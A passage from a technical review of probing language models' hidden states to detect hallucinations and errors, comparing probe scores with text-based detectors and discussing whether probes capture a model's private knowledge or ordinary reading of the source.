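A high AUROC doesn't show how much a probe would add to information that is already available more cheaply. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this directly. They first built a detector from everything except hidden states: the answer itself, its length and format, its full text, the prompt, and a set of signals such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. They trained a logistic regression on each of these and another to combine the results. They then added a probe's score to the combination and measured the gain:

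Δ = AUROC(with hidden states) − AUROC(without hidden states).

There were two tasks, both about cybersecurity. In the first, a model had to recall the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness from its description, and a response counted as an error if it gave a number that doesn't exist. The second was a multiple-choice test. The table gives AUROC for detecting errors:

| Task and model | Without hidden states | Hidden states alone | Both |
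|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue numbers, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Catalogue numbers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

On the first task, hidden states scored well alone, at 0.91 to 0.94, but adding them to the other detector raised its score by no more than 0.004. A better way of reading Qwen's states increased the gain only from 0.002 to 0.004. There was little room for improvement because a classifier given only the catalogue number already detected Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.983. Hidden states were more useful on the multiple-choice test, but Llama's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when Li and colleagues gave the other detector the model's full explanation as well as its chosen option.

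Both tasks concern factual errors and have no source to compare the answer with, so we can't assume gains of the same size for summaries. The method still applies, because beating a weak alternative such as perplexity doesn't show that a probe would improve a good checker.

Rathmayr and colleagues came closest to such a test for open-book errors when they took a weighted average of the probe's score and LettuceDetect's. The average reached an AUROC of 0.924 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.864 for LettuceDetect alone, so the two detectors must make somewhat different mistakes. But this result pools the tasks and writers, and averaging LettuceDetect's score with that of a second large text-based checker might have helped just as much.

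### Private information or ordinary reading?

The success of observers is evidence about what a probe detects. A probe may detect information that only the model that wrote the summary has about its own error, such as internal states that show it was guessing. Or it may detect whether the source supports the summary, which any competent model represents to some extent when it reads the two together. In the second case, probing the writer offers no special advantage, and probing a stronger reader should work better.

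The best evidence for private information comes from closed-book questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes read that model's own states at the end of the question, and others read the states of a different model given the same question. Across all questions, the model's own states gave little or no advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so signs that a question was hard for one model also predicted failure for another.

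When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own states were better in all nine comparisons on factual questions, by about 5%, but had no advantage in mathematics. The advantage on factual questions grew through the layers, which the researchers link to each model retrieving information from its own memory.

Other closed-book results favour a strong reader over the writer. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B's exam answers were correct better than Llama3-70B did. Mrykhin and Malykh trained a detector on each of several models' answers to trivia questions, then tested every detector on every model's answers. Each detector generally did best on answers from its own model, as expected if a model has private information about its own answers. But the best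 detector for each model's answers was usually the one that read the largest model, Qwen3-32B.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found something similar in longer texts. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, they trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations in answers written from memory. Probes trained on one model also detected such inventions in text by other models, and the researchers conclude that the probes had learned general patterns of hallucination.

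A trained probe still cannot be moved from one observer to another. *CHORD* (2026) took probes that worked well on one 8-billion-parameter model and applied them directly to the hidden states of two others, and the probes' AUROC fell almost to chance. Two models can represent the same information in different directions, so each observer needs its own probe. Once trained, that probe can be used on text from many writers.

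There is good reason to expect the summarising model's internal states to hold less private information than they would in a closed-book task. Closed-book answers depend on the model's memory, and another model can only guess at what that contains. A summary can be checked against the article, so another model can find out whether a date should be March or April without reading the summarising model's states.

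An observer could even have an advantage when the writer has misread the source. If a summariser misreads the Eastmere article as saying that the work starts in April, it may well repeat the mistake when it rereads the article, and its states would look much as they do for a correct date. A different model that reads the article correctly should represent a mismatch between the summary and the article. The writer's states might be more useful when the error comes from uncertainty, such as between a lorry and a storm. Another model might not be uncertain at the same point, but it could still detect that the article mentions neither.

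True additions are a problem on either view. An observer that has learned the goat's breed may find the extra sentence as unremarkable as the writer did. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, offer one way to deal with this. Their observer reads the same response twice, once with the source and once without it, and the detector uses the difference between the two hidden states of each token:

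Δh = h_with − h_without.

If the source supports a word, adding the source should change how the observer represents that word. The representation of a fact from memory should change less. Some supported words also change little, because an earlier part of the response has already stated the same information. The method uses attention weights to estimate how much of the source's influence reaches a word through earlier words, and also gives the classifier a difference adjusted for that influence. Furumai and colleagues report that the method located unsupported words better than SAPLMA and RAGLens, which they ran on the same observers with the source present. They tested it only on question answering, so it is unknown whether it would separate true additions from supported content in summaries.

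On present evidence, ordinary reading better explains most of what observer probes detect in summaries. The observers had no access to the writers' states, yet they reached some of the highest scores on RAGTruth's summaries, and CH-Wang and colleagues found no significant benefit from reading the writer itself. Private information in the writer's states could still make a small contribution. To measure it, researchers could have two equally capable models summarise the same articles, then train probes on both models' states for both sets of summaries. If each model's errors were easier to detect from its own states than from the other model's, that would be evidence of private information. If one model's states worked better for both sets, the difference would more likely come from how well that model reads.
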